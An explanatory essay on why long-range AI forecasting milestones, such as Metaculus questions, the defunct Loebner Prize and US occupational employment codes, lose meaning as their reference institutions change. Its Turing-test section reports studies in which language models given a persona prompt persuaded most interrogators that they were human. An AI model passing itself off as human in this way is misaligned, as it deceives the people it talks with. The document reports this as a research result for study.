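# Writing AI transformation milestones that stay meaningful as the institutions they reference dissolve

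## What a forecasting milestone measures, and how its meaning can change

A forecasting milestone is a stated future event or threshold to which people attach a probability or a date. Examples include a computer program winning a particular prize and employment in some occupation falling by half. Researchers, governments and hobbyists use milestones to turn vague predictions about artificial intelligence into claims that people can check later. Much of the interest is in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

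Forecasters usually rely on an existing institution, such as a statistical office, a prize jury or a ministry, to decide whether a milestone has been reached. This causes little trouble for a forecast about next year. But by 2045 the statistical office may have closed, redrawn its categories or carried on with little left to count. The forecast then either cannot be resolved or answers a question that nobody meant to ask. The second outcome is worse because it may go unnoticed.

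### How a question gets its answer

Metaculus is an online platform that gathers forecasts from the public and scores them. A question can be binary (will X happen by a given date?), numeric (what value will Y take?) or about a date (when will X happen?). Forecasters put probabilities on the possible answers and can revise them until the question closes. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. When an administrator applies these rules, the question "resolves" and the forecasters get their scores. One question, on whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, resolved No because the rate fell below 5% before then. Another, on the next Public Health Emergency of International Concern, resolved to July 23, 2022, the day the World Health Organization declared one.

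Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two careful readers should agree, before and after the event, about which outcomes count. If they don't, one of them will get a bad score for reading the text differently rather than for misjudging the world. Metaculus therefore strongly prefers to follow the literal wording. Background material doesn't override the criteria, and Metaculus asks question writers in its *question writing* guide to make the title and wording match the resolution conditions. In its competitions, Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision.

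Sometimes the rules yield no answer, and nobody gets a score. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the state of the world is too unclear to call, for instance because reports conflict or the expected data source has disappeared. It is Annulled when the state of the world is clear enough but the criteria did not cover what happened, or an assumption behind them failed. According to Metaculus, question authors often assume, without saying so, that a data source will keep its methodology.

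Authors can guard against this with a fallback rule, which states how to resolve the question if its source disappears or stops being representative. On Metaculus, if administrators judge a source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the default is to try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question's text forbids that. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question. Both approaches depend on someone knowing what the old source was for, which may not be written in the criteria.

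The chance that a question will go unscored distorts the forecasts people give. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2040. If it does, she sees a 75% chance that the question's source collapses and the question is Annulled; otherwise it resolves Yes. If AI does not transform the economy, the question resolves No. The scored outcomes are then Yes, with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and No, with probability 0.60. Under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, her best forecast is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%, which is little more than a third of the probability she gives to transformation. She is forecasting honestly, but the figure is low because the question is annulled only in futures where AI transforms the economy, which are the ones the question was written to learn about.

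### Why AI questions lean on institutions

Metaculus tells question writers to ask about tangible, objective facts. It considers "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and suggests asking instead for the US score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*. This is good advice in ordinary times. Freedom House, the Washington organisation that publishes the score, has a method and a long run of past scores that forecasters can start from, and the administrator only has to look up a number. But the question depends on Freedom House publishing a comparable score in 2050, and the organisation may not exist in some of the futures that a person asking about collapse has in mind.

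Long-range AI questions are built the same way for the same reasons. No institution announced the industrial revolution, and there is no reason to expect one to announce transformative AI, so question writers use figures that institutions do publish, such as employment by occupational code, growth rates, and expert-coded indices of democracy.

Some milestones define the event directly instead, but forecasts can then depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A layperson might take the two phrases as near synonyms, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Changing the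 framing within one definition can move the estimates by another ten to fifteen years.

Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. Every lost question therefore matters, because it takes many questions to distinguish a forecaster who gave 70% from one who gave 60%, and few AI milestones have come due.

### Construct and indicator

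The construct is what a forecaster wants to know about, and the indicator is the observable quantity or event that stands for it. In the example above, national collapse is the construct and the Freedom House score is the indicator.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls questions "misaligned" when their literal wording doesn't match their intent. It rightly adds that a proxy is fine if it carries enough information about what one cares about. Credible media reports, for example, are enough to resolve a question about who won a presidential election. But how much information a proxy carries can change between when an author picks it and when the question resolves. Indicator drift is a change over time in how an indicator relates to the construct it is meant to measure.

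Control over decisions is a construct prone to this problem because "control" has two meanings. Formal control is the recognised right to decide, and real control is the ability to determine what is decided. Economists call these formal and real authority, and have a theory of how they diverge inside organisations. Institutions keep good records of formal control but rather poor records of real control.

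At a hypothetical bank, loan officers sign off on 95% of loan files in the first year, and their judgment affects the decision in 60% of them. Ten years later, they still sign off on 95%, but software does most of the assessing, and human judgment affects the decision in only 10%. A milestone such as "human officers will still sign off on at least 90% of loan files" resolves Yes in both years because the officers' formal control hasn't changed, even though they have lost most of their real control.

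### The measurement model

Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, since they too want to know about things that nobody can observe directly, such as stress or intelligence, and have only test answers to go on. Their basic equation, for an indicator at time t, is:

x(t) = τ(t) + λ(t)·η(t) + error

At the bank, x(t) is the percentage of files with a human signature. The construct, η(t) (eta), is the percentage of decisions that the human's judgment affects. The loading, λ(t) (lambda), is the number of percentage points by which x changes when η changes by one point. The intercept, τ(t) (tau), is the value of x when η is zero, which is the signature rate of an officer whose judgment affects no decisions. The error is the remaining noise, which the bank example sets to zero.

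An indicator has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way at different times or in different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, written here as F(x | η, g) = F(x | η), where F is the distribution of scores x, η is a person's true level on the construct, and g is the person's group. Once we know the true level, also knowing the group should not change the scores we expect. The definition covers change over time if g stands for dates instead of groups. Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

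Full invariance is a demanding condition, so researchers test for it in steps. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque, 2026) does this for three well-being questionnaires that 237 Flemish schoolteachers filled in three times, two months apart. The lowest step is *configural* invariance, in which the same indicators go with the same constructs on each occasion. Any comparison requires this, but it isn't enough for comparing amounts. *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings λ, so a researcher can ask whether stress still goes together with, say, sick leave as strongly as it used to. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts τ, and only then can the researcher say that average stress has gone up or down. (A further step, residual invariance, adds equal error variances.) Under *partial* invariance, some loadings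 or intercepts stay equal while the researcher lets others vary. Simulation studies suggest that comparisons of averages can still be valid in this case, as long as at least two indicators of each construct stay invariant.

A milestone is nearly always a claim about a level ("at least 90% of loan files"), so it needs scalar invariance to keep its meaning. Many researchers have stopped at metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, argued against the widespread belief that this is enough. Van de Velde and colleagues tabulate earlier studies, including an Italian one in which a burnout questionnaire, given to 369 hospital staff twice, 16 months apart, had metric but not scalar invariance. Still, of the 11 tabulated studies that tested for scalar invariance, nine found it. This is fairly reassuring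 about questionnaires over intervals of a week to two years, but it is weak evidence about a government statistic over twenty years.

### The loan files, worked through

If λ stays at 0.5, then in the first year 95 = τ + 0.5 × 60, so τ is 65. Ten years later 95 = τ + 0.5 × 10, so τ is 90. The 50-point fall in human influence would have lowered the signature rate by 25 points, but the intercept τ rose by 25, so the rate stayed at 95 and didn't reflect the fall.

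That calculation used the 10%, though, and an outsider with only the signature rate does not have the 10%. The outsider has 95 and 95. With λ fixed, all that follows is that the change in τ plus half the change in η equals zero, which is one equation with two unknowns. If λ can move too, the possibilities multiply. Three of the stories that fit the second figure perfectly are these:

| What happened by the later year | τ | λ | η | x |
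|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 65 | 0.5 | 60 | 95 |
| Human influence fell and the intercept rose | 90 | 0.5 | 10 | 95 |
| The signature became a routine that no longer depends on influence | 95 | 0 | any value | 95 |

Watching the series for longer doesn't help, since each new year brings one more equation and at least two more unknowns.

A second indicator does help if it is stable. Suppose the bank also records how often the officer changes a draft decision, and this rate follows y = 2 + 0.4·η in both years. It is then 26% in the first year and 6% in the later one. An outsider can use the 6% to calculate η = (6 − 2)/0.4 = 10, then put that into the first equation to recover τ = 90 and measure how much the signature rate has drifted.

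This depends entirely on the assumption of stability. If the drafts got better, the officer would change fewer of them while weighing every file as carefully as before, and the intercept of y would have fallen with no loss of influence. If both intercepts can move, there are two equations for three unknowns, and adding a third drifting indicator gives three equations for four unknowns. Somebody therefore has to argue, on grounds outside the data, that at least one indicator has stayed stable. Two stable indicators are better than one because each provides a check on the other.

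### Did rising IQ scores measure rising intelligence?

Intelligence testing is the classic real example. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a rise called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Either people had become more intelligent or the relation between the scores and intelligence had changed, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

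Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004), in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, re-examined five data sets in which an earlier and a later cohort had taken the same test. The data covered Dutch adults from 1967 and 1999, Danish conscripts from 1988 and 1998, Estonian schoolchildren from the mid-1930s and the late 1990s, and two comparisons of young people in the Netherlands about a decade apart. For each data set, they fitted the equation above to all the subtests in both cohorts at once, then required first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal. Invariance across cohorts did not hold, in large part because the intercepts had shifted. Scores on some subtests had risen more, and on others less, than any common rise in the underlying abilities would predict. The abilities that the tests were supposed to measure may still have risen, but the gain in scores can't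 be read as a gain of the same size in those abilities.

Researchers still disagree about what did rise. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, studied 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between 1957 and 1999 on three editions of the same test. Gains on the subtests were not strictly proportional to how closely each subtest tracks general ability. Scores on the performance subtests, which include puzzles and block designs, rose more than proportionality would predict, and scores on the verbal subtests rose less.

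A test can also show that invariance holds. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) compared 19,474 German students from 2012, 2018 and 2022 on 16 problems about sequences of geometric figures. Scores fell by 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points per decade. Even a strict version of invariance fitted the data well, so they interpreted the fall as a real decline in ability.

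The students of 2012 worked on paper and the later ones on computers, and most of the decline falls between 2012 and 2018. An invariance test would detect a change of format that made some problems harder relative to others, but not one that made every problem harder in proportion to its loading, because the data would look the same as if ability had fallen. This problem applies beyond IQ, since comparing indicators with one another can't detect a drift they all share.

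### Four ways for an indicator to fail

An indicator can end, as when an agency drops a data series or a sponsor withdraws a prize. There is then no x(t) to look up, and the question can't be resolved as written. But the failure is at least easy to see, and the question's author can write a fallback rule for it.

It can also continue under new rules. The publisher changes a definition on a known date, and τ or λ jumps. IQ test publishers do this deliberately when they periodically reset the average to 100, so the same people tend to score lower on a new edition than on the old one. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the jump can have serious consequences, since American authorities use IQ cutoffs to diagnose intellectual disability and to decide who is eligible for the death penalty. Researchers can measure the jump by giving both editions to the same people. More generally, an overlap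 period, when the old and new measures both run, makes it possible to convert between them. Without one, a question written under the old definition has no clear answer under the new one.

Neither happened at the invented bank. The signature kept its name and definition while its substance changed, on no particular date and without announcement. This is the worst kind of failure for forecasting, because a question is resolved as Ambiguous or Annulled only when somebody notices a problem, and here it resolves cleanly to Yes.

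Finally, people may try to change an indicator because others are watching it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more an organisation uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Campbell's law thus adds to Goodhart's the damage done to the institution being measured, such as a school or a police force. AI benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare their models, have a mild form of this problem. Sarma and colleagues attribute their quick decay partly to optimisation pressure, and note that leading benchmarks often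 saturate within two years of release.

The pressure rarely has to come from the forecast. If a regulator began to accept signatures as proof of human oversight, the bank would make sure it collected them, whether or not a forecast depended on them. The resulting figure could be the same 95% that innocent drift produces, but the remedy would differ because a bank that manages one published figure can learn to manage its replacement.

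### Where the analogy is thin

Psychometric methods were developed for data that most milestones don't provide. Oberleiter and colleagues had 16 problems and thousands of students per cohort. With that many answers, one can estimate each λ from how the items vary together, then check whether equal intercepts fit. A typical milestone has one indicator, observed once, on the day the question resolves. That isn't enough data to estimate λ, which is why the 0.5 in the loan example was an assumption, or to tell drift from noise.

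A milestone's construct is also less certain to persist than the one Van de Velde and colleagues studied. They could plausibly assume, and then test, that stress in one month is the same sort of thing as stress two months later. If by 2045 credit moves continuously between software agents and nobody applies for a loan, there are no loan decisions, so the share that a human affects is undefined. This is a failure at the configural step, and adding a second indicator would not fix it.

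So for most milestones the equation cannot serve as a statistical test, but it can still help authors write more carefully. An author who has to say what τ and λ stand for will at least notice that "95% of files have a signature" assumes a steady link between signing and deciding. It is best to look for a second indicator, preferably one that would drift for different reasons, while the old institution still works and somebody can compare the two indicators.

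## The Turing test prize that closed before the questions about it were settled

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest, held from 1991 to 2019, for computer programs that try to pass as human in conversation. Hugh Loebner launched it in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. It was based on a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for arguing about whether machines can think. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program, without knowing which is which, and then has to pick out the person.

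Question writers on Metaculus used the Prize as a yardstick for AI at least twice. One question asked when the Prize would award its silver medal and ended without an answer. The other, which is still open, asks when "weakly general" AI will arrive.

### The medals and the end of the contest

Each year's most humanlike program won a bronze medal and, in most years, a few thousand dollars. Loebner also offered two one-time awards, which no program won. The silver medal and $25,000 would go to the first program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. The gold medal and $100,000 would go to the first to do the same in a test that included images and sound, after which the contest would close for good.

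The difficulty of winning silver depended on the year. Judges had five minutes with each participant in 2003, five minutes for a program and a person together in 2008, and 25 minutes for the pair from 2010. In 2018, each of the four judges questioned four pairs, and a program needed to fool half of the judges to take silver.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Others complained that the contest rewarded jokes and evasion. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won five times, pointed out that a program that gives the exact population of Norway does not seem very human, so a contestant does better to withhold such answers.

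In 2019 the organisers dropped the Turing test from the Prize. Over four days in Swansea, members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with 17 programs that they knew to be programs. Because there were no hidden humans, no program could have won silver under the old rules. The Prize was defunct by 2020.

### One question closed, one still open

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after the last contest. Five people forecast on it, with a median date of July 2031 and a 0.5% chance of a date after 2100. It resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. Read literally, the question's correct answer was probably "never", but nobody could confirm that while a new sponsor might still revive the Prize. A forecaster who had noticed the closure and put all their probability on the latest dates got no credit.

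Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has had far more attention. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can assign to the right noun;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
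- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four specialised programs.

The Winograd schemas and the Atari game don't depend on any institution, since both are files that anyone can copy and run. The SAT criterion is also well protected against changes to the exam, because it names papers from a fixed period. Its weakness is the limit on training data. Developers rarely publish what their models trained on, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SATs. Read strictly, the limit could exclude systems for which the mathematics is trivial. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence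 (2026) that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder exam.

The remaining criterion, the Turing test, is the only one that took its standard from an institution. The word "would" helps, because a test can be of the type that would win a medal even if nobody awards the medal any more. But it leaves unclear whether an administrator should use the five minutes used in 2008 or the 25 minutes used in 2018. The linked Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026*, wasn't much help either. By December 2024 it had closed to predictions, with the community at 60%, but had not been resolved.

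Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, from April 2027 to June 2028, even though AI improved quickly during that time. New forecasters could explain some of the change, but forecasters may also have begun to doubt that anyone would hold the required test. In the second half of 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. About 1,800 people had forecast, and the question was still open.

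### A pass in five minutes

Researchers still run Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. They ran the test with undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, separately, with paid online participants. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with 56% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

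Both models had instructions to play a character. According to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), the character was a rather introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and the researchers chose it after trying several prompts. Without the character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by linguistic style and the flow of the conversation, and only 12% tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

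The effect of the prompt is a serious problem if the test is meant to measure intelligence. Adding the character changed the model's score by 37 points, though the model, and presumably its intelligence, stayed the same. Bergen draws a similar conclusion in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the version published in a journal in May 2026. He thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Programs once failed because they knew and understood too little, so higher scores went with greater intelligence, but a model can now fail because it is too knowledgeable and polite.

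Does the 73% amount to a silver medal? One can work out how often a program would fool at least two of four judges if each judge independently picked it at the rates Jones and Bergen found:

| System | Rate at which interrogators picked it | Chance of fooling at least two of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 with character | 56% | 77% |
| A perfect imitator | 50% | 69% |
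| GPT-4.5 without character | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |

ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If these rates had applied at the Loebner Prize, it would have had almost a one in four chance of silver, and with several finalists every year somebody would soon have won, but nobody did. Loebner judges, who had more time and practice, must have been much harder to fool than these interrogators, so the 94% can't be taken at face value. The table also shows that a perfect imitator would miss the medal through bad luck 31% of the time, so one contest could never show that a program passes "reliably".

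Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 participants and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired. Popular AI reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on a very short chat. But the interrogators were still not experts, and nobody showed that the same system met the other three criteria.

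Bigger studies aren't necessarily closer to the old format. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, but conversation was only one of six tasks, which included captioning images and estimating colours.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* argued that a five-minute test is not enough to declare a pass. Metaculus has a separate question with a stricter standard, a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in which the human participants try to stop the AI from passing. In October 2025, the median forecast for that question was May 2029, about two years later than the median forecast for weakly general AI recorded in August 2025. The gap is odd if the silver-medal test was meant to be nearly as hard.

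### What if nobody holds the test?

Some forecasters object that the weakly general AI question could stay open for years after AI can do everything on the list, because someone has to organise a suitable test and someone has to enter a model that tries to pass as human. AI companies have little reason to enter one. They train their chatbots to be open about being AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can identify a chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon and seeing it refuse.

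Jones and Bergen's results weaken the part of this objection about building a model, since a prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 convincing for five minutes. They do little to weaken the part about organising. The Loebner Prize offered $25,000 and a yearly chance to win it, and a lab that could win today would gain little beyond the publicity that the five-minute result has already received.

The delay could be large. Suppose that once AI is capable, there is a fixed chance p each year that somebody enters a suitable system in a suitable test. The average wait is then 1/p years. To use invented values, that is four years if p is 25% and 20 years if p is 5%. A forecast of the resolution date is therefore partly a forecast of p, which has little to do with AI.

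Such a delay would also distort other questions. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median in the second half of 2026 was 28.1. If the gap is measured from the date the weakly general AI question resolves, a two-year wait for a test would make a true gap of 28 months look like four.

Metaculus administrators could accept a different test as a functional equivalent. That would resolve the question, but forecasters would have to guess how lenient the administrators will be.

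### A bet that comes with its own test

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor avoided most of this in 2002, when they bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil says it will. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which don't refer to any existing contest. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation devoted to long-term thinking, administers the bet, and a committee of three writes the detailed procedures.

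Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on the committee or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who can represent a middle position. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints whoever best represents the views in the essay he wrote for the bet. The general rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. The essays and the reference to Turing give later members a record of what the test was for, whereas a Metaculus administrator often has no such record.

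The test is far more demanding than anything the Loebner Prize tried. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

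The bet also deals with the objection that nobody will hold the test. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil, who wants a pass, can supply the computer. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins, so there is a result either way. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about the bet, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

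The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor also has weak points. It depends entirely on the Long Now Foundation, and the rules name no successor. They also require judges to be human in the 2001 sense of the word, with intelligence not enhanced by machines, "whether used externally" or implanted. Taken literally, this might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, which by 2029 could be most of the people qualified to judge. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably meant to exclude cyborgs.

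A committee and a deadline work well for a bet between two people who care about the outcome, but Metaculus has thousands of questions and can't set up a committee for each.

### When the yardstick is the platform itself

Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021) concerned making forecasts on Metaculus, so the institution it referenced was the platform's own crowd. It was due to run until 2300. The median forecast was 2031 in March 2025 and had reached August 2032 by the time Metaculus annulled the question.

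Metaculus gives no reason on the question's page, but its choice of Annulled over Ambiguous suggests a problem with the question itself rather than conflicting evidence about AI. Perhaps "humans on Metaculus" stopped being a clean comparison group once bots had tournaments there and people could consult AI before forecasting. Another question about the platform itself, on when the Metaculus algorithm would break its worst prediction record, also went unscored because Metaculus (2022) resolved it as Ambiguous.

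It was a bad time to lose the question about AI forecasters, because people now disagree about the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that professional forecasters were still beating individual bots as of May. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from the same year, accepts claims that AI systems have overtaken the best humans and are making large profits on prediction markets. Metaculus has a narrower question, which stood at 98% in June 2026, on whether an AI will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. This question should be easier to resolve if somebody holds such a tournament, because there would be a list of entrants and a final score.

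### A theorem without a paper

Cotra's predictions show that similar trouble can arise within months. In January 2026 she named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave the five easier ones about an 80% chance and the five harder ones 20%. She scored them in August with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

One of the easier tasks was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable thought an AI had probably done this somewhere without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol but thought it was unclear, partly because AI agents might manage it if someone went to more trouble and expense than a child's party would justify. Again, the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence about whether AI can do the task.

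A harder task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. Cotra assumed her prediction had been beaten. But when she posted about it, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. She eventually called the prediction ambiguous, though Planned Obsolescence also describes it as "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

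A publishable paper was a sensible indicator in January. Human mathematicians who can prove an important theorem can usually write it up, or have a co-author who can, so there had been little reason to specify whether the milestone was about proving or writing, but AI agents acquired the two abilities at different times.

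## Job titles: forecasting employment through a change of occupational codes

A job title, like a publishable paper, bundles tasks that people have usually done together. Forecasts about AI and work rely heavily on these bundles because governments count workers by occupation. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), a public collection of such forecasts, opened in April of that year. It has 93 questions about the United States, counting each target year (2027, 2030 and 2035) separately, but only 14 are about 2027.

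Thirty-five of the 93 questions ask how employment in one of 15 occupations will change relative to 2025. Another ten ask about median wages in particular occupations. The rest cover topics such as total employment, unemployment among new graduates and labour's share of national income. In 2036, Metaculus will award $20,000 in prizes for the long-range questions.

These were some of the forecasts on 5 December 2026:

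| Change in employment relative to 2025 | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half of the probability for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
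| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

For 2027, the forecasters expected very little change, with a median of 0% for all workers and −1.4% for software developers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is more optimistic about the longer run. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment growing by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. Different expectations about AI seem to explain most of the gap, since the Hub's median for 2035 rises to +0.7% if AI stops improving on benchmarks.

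Forecasters have become more certain about software developer employment in 2035. According to Metaculus, the interquartile range of the forecast narrowed from 60 percentage points in June 2026 to 37 by December. That is still wide, but an error of 20 or 30 points in the official count could now ruin a forecaster's score.

The official count for the occupation questions comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. It samples about 1.1 million workplaces over three years and produces yearly estimates for about 830 occupations.

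### How a worker gets a code

The survey sorts workers with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal agencies must use when they publish occupational statistics. The 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code, grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* distinguishes a job, the work one person does, from an occupation, a group of jobs that share certain tasks. For example, the work of one "coronary care unit staff nurse" is a job within the occupation Registered Nurses.

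For most codes, a worker's training doesn't matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* explains that if an engineer works as a drafter, the employer should report them as a drafter. Someone whose work spans two occupations goes under the one that requires more skill. The code depends on where the person spends the most time only if the skill levels are about equal.

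Under this rule, a change in occupational code can be a poor measure of how much of a person's work AI has taken over. A software developer might spend 30 hours a week programming and 10 designing systems, and be classified as a developer because of the design work, which takes more skill. If AI takes over the programming and she spends the whole week on design, her occupational code stays the same although three quarters of her week has changed. If AI takes over the design instead, she could be reclassified into a less skilled occupation even though only a quarter of her week has changed.

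### The revision due in 2028

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office responsible for the SOC, plans a new edition for 2028. It asked the public for suggestions in June 2024. More than a year later, a committee of federal agencies was still reviewing them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The committee will next publish its recommendations and invite comments. As of January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* gave no date for that step. It still listed the final codes for release in 2027 and adoption by agencies from 2028, but a delay would not be surprising.

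Nobody outside the process can know yet which codes will change. The proposal in the first notice would keep the major groups and the rules for assigning workers, so most changes should come at the finer levels. The notice listed care workers and emergency telephone operators for review, but people could propose other occupations. Computer occupations were among the areas with the most significant changes in 2018.

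The employer survey will take longer to switch than the schedule suggests, because each year's estimates pool three years of answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a history of the survey, describes the last changeover. The estimates for May 2019 and May 2020 mixed the 2010 and 2018 codes and included some combined occupations that appear in neither edition. The survey did not run fully on the 2018 codes until May 2021.

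With the same lag, the estimates for May 2029 and May 2030 would use a hybrid of the old and new codes. The Hub's 2027 questions would resolve on the old codes, its 2030 questions probably on the hybrid, and its 2035 questions on the new codes.

One argument on the Hub uses data from a hybrid year, 2010, when the survey's May estimates mixed the 2000 and 2010 codes. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster employed by Metaculus, thinks jobs may disappear more slowly than AI's abilities would suggest. As Metaculus reports, he points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even after technology had made their work more or less obsolete. The halving is probably real, but anyone who wants to use its exact speed should check what happened to the occupation's code.

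### Programmers and developers

The SOC has separate codes for computer programmers (15-1251) and software developers (15-1252), which surprises people. *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, began from the Bureau's figure of 147,400 programmers in 2022. A trader there objected to an official figure of about 140,000 on the grounds that Microsoft alone must have that many. He then learned that the Bureau counts developers separately and that they far outnumber programmers.

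TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, notes that the job title "programmer" has been in decline for decades. But it thinks mass unemployment among software developers is unlikely soon, because people still have to design new products and verify that the software matches the design. Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years* summarises a press report from March 2025. The technology writer Bernard Marr, citing the *Washington Post*, reports a similar split, with a fall of almost 30% for programmers but only about 3% for software development as a whole.

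Renaming jobs can produce a gap like this on its own. Suppose a country has 100,000 programmers and a million developers, and its statistical agency starts counting 30,000 of the programmers as developers, though nobody's work has changed. The number of programmers then falls by 30% and the number of developers rises by 3%, while the total number of people making software stays the same.

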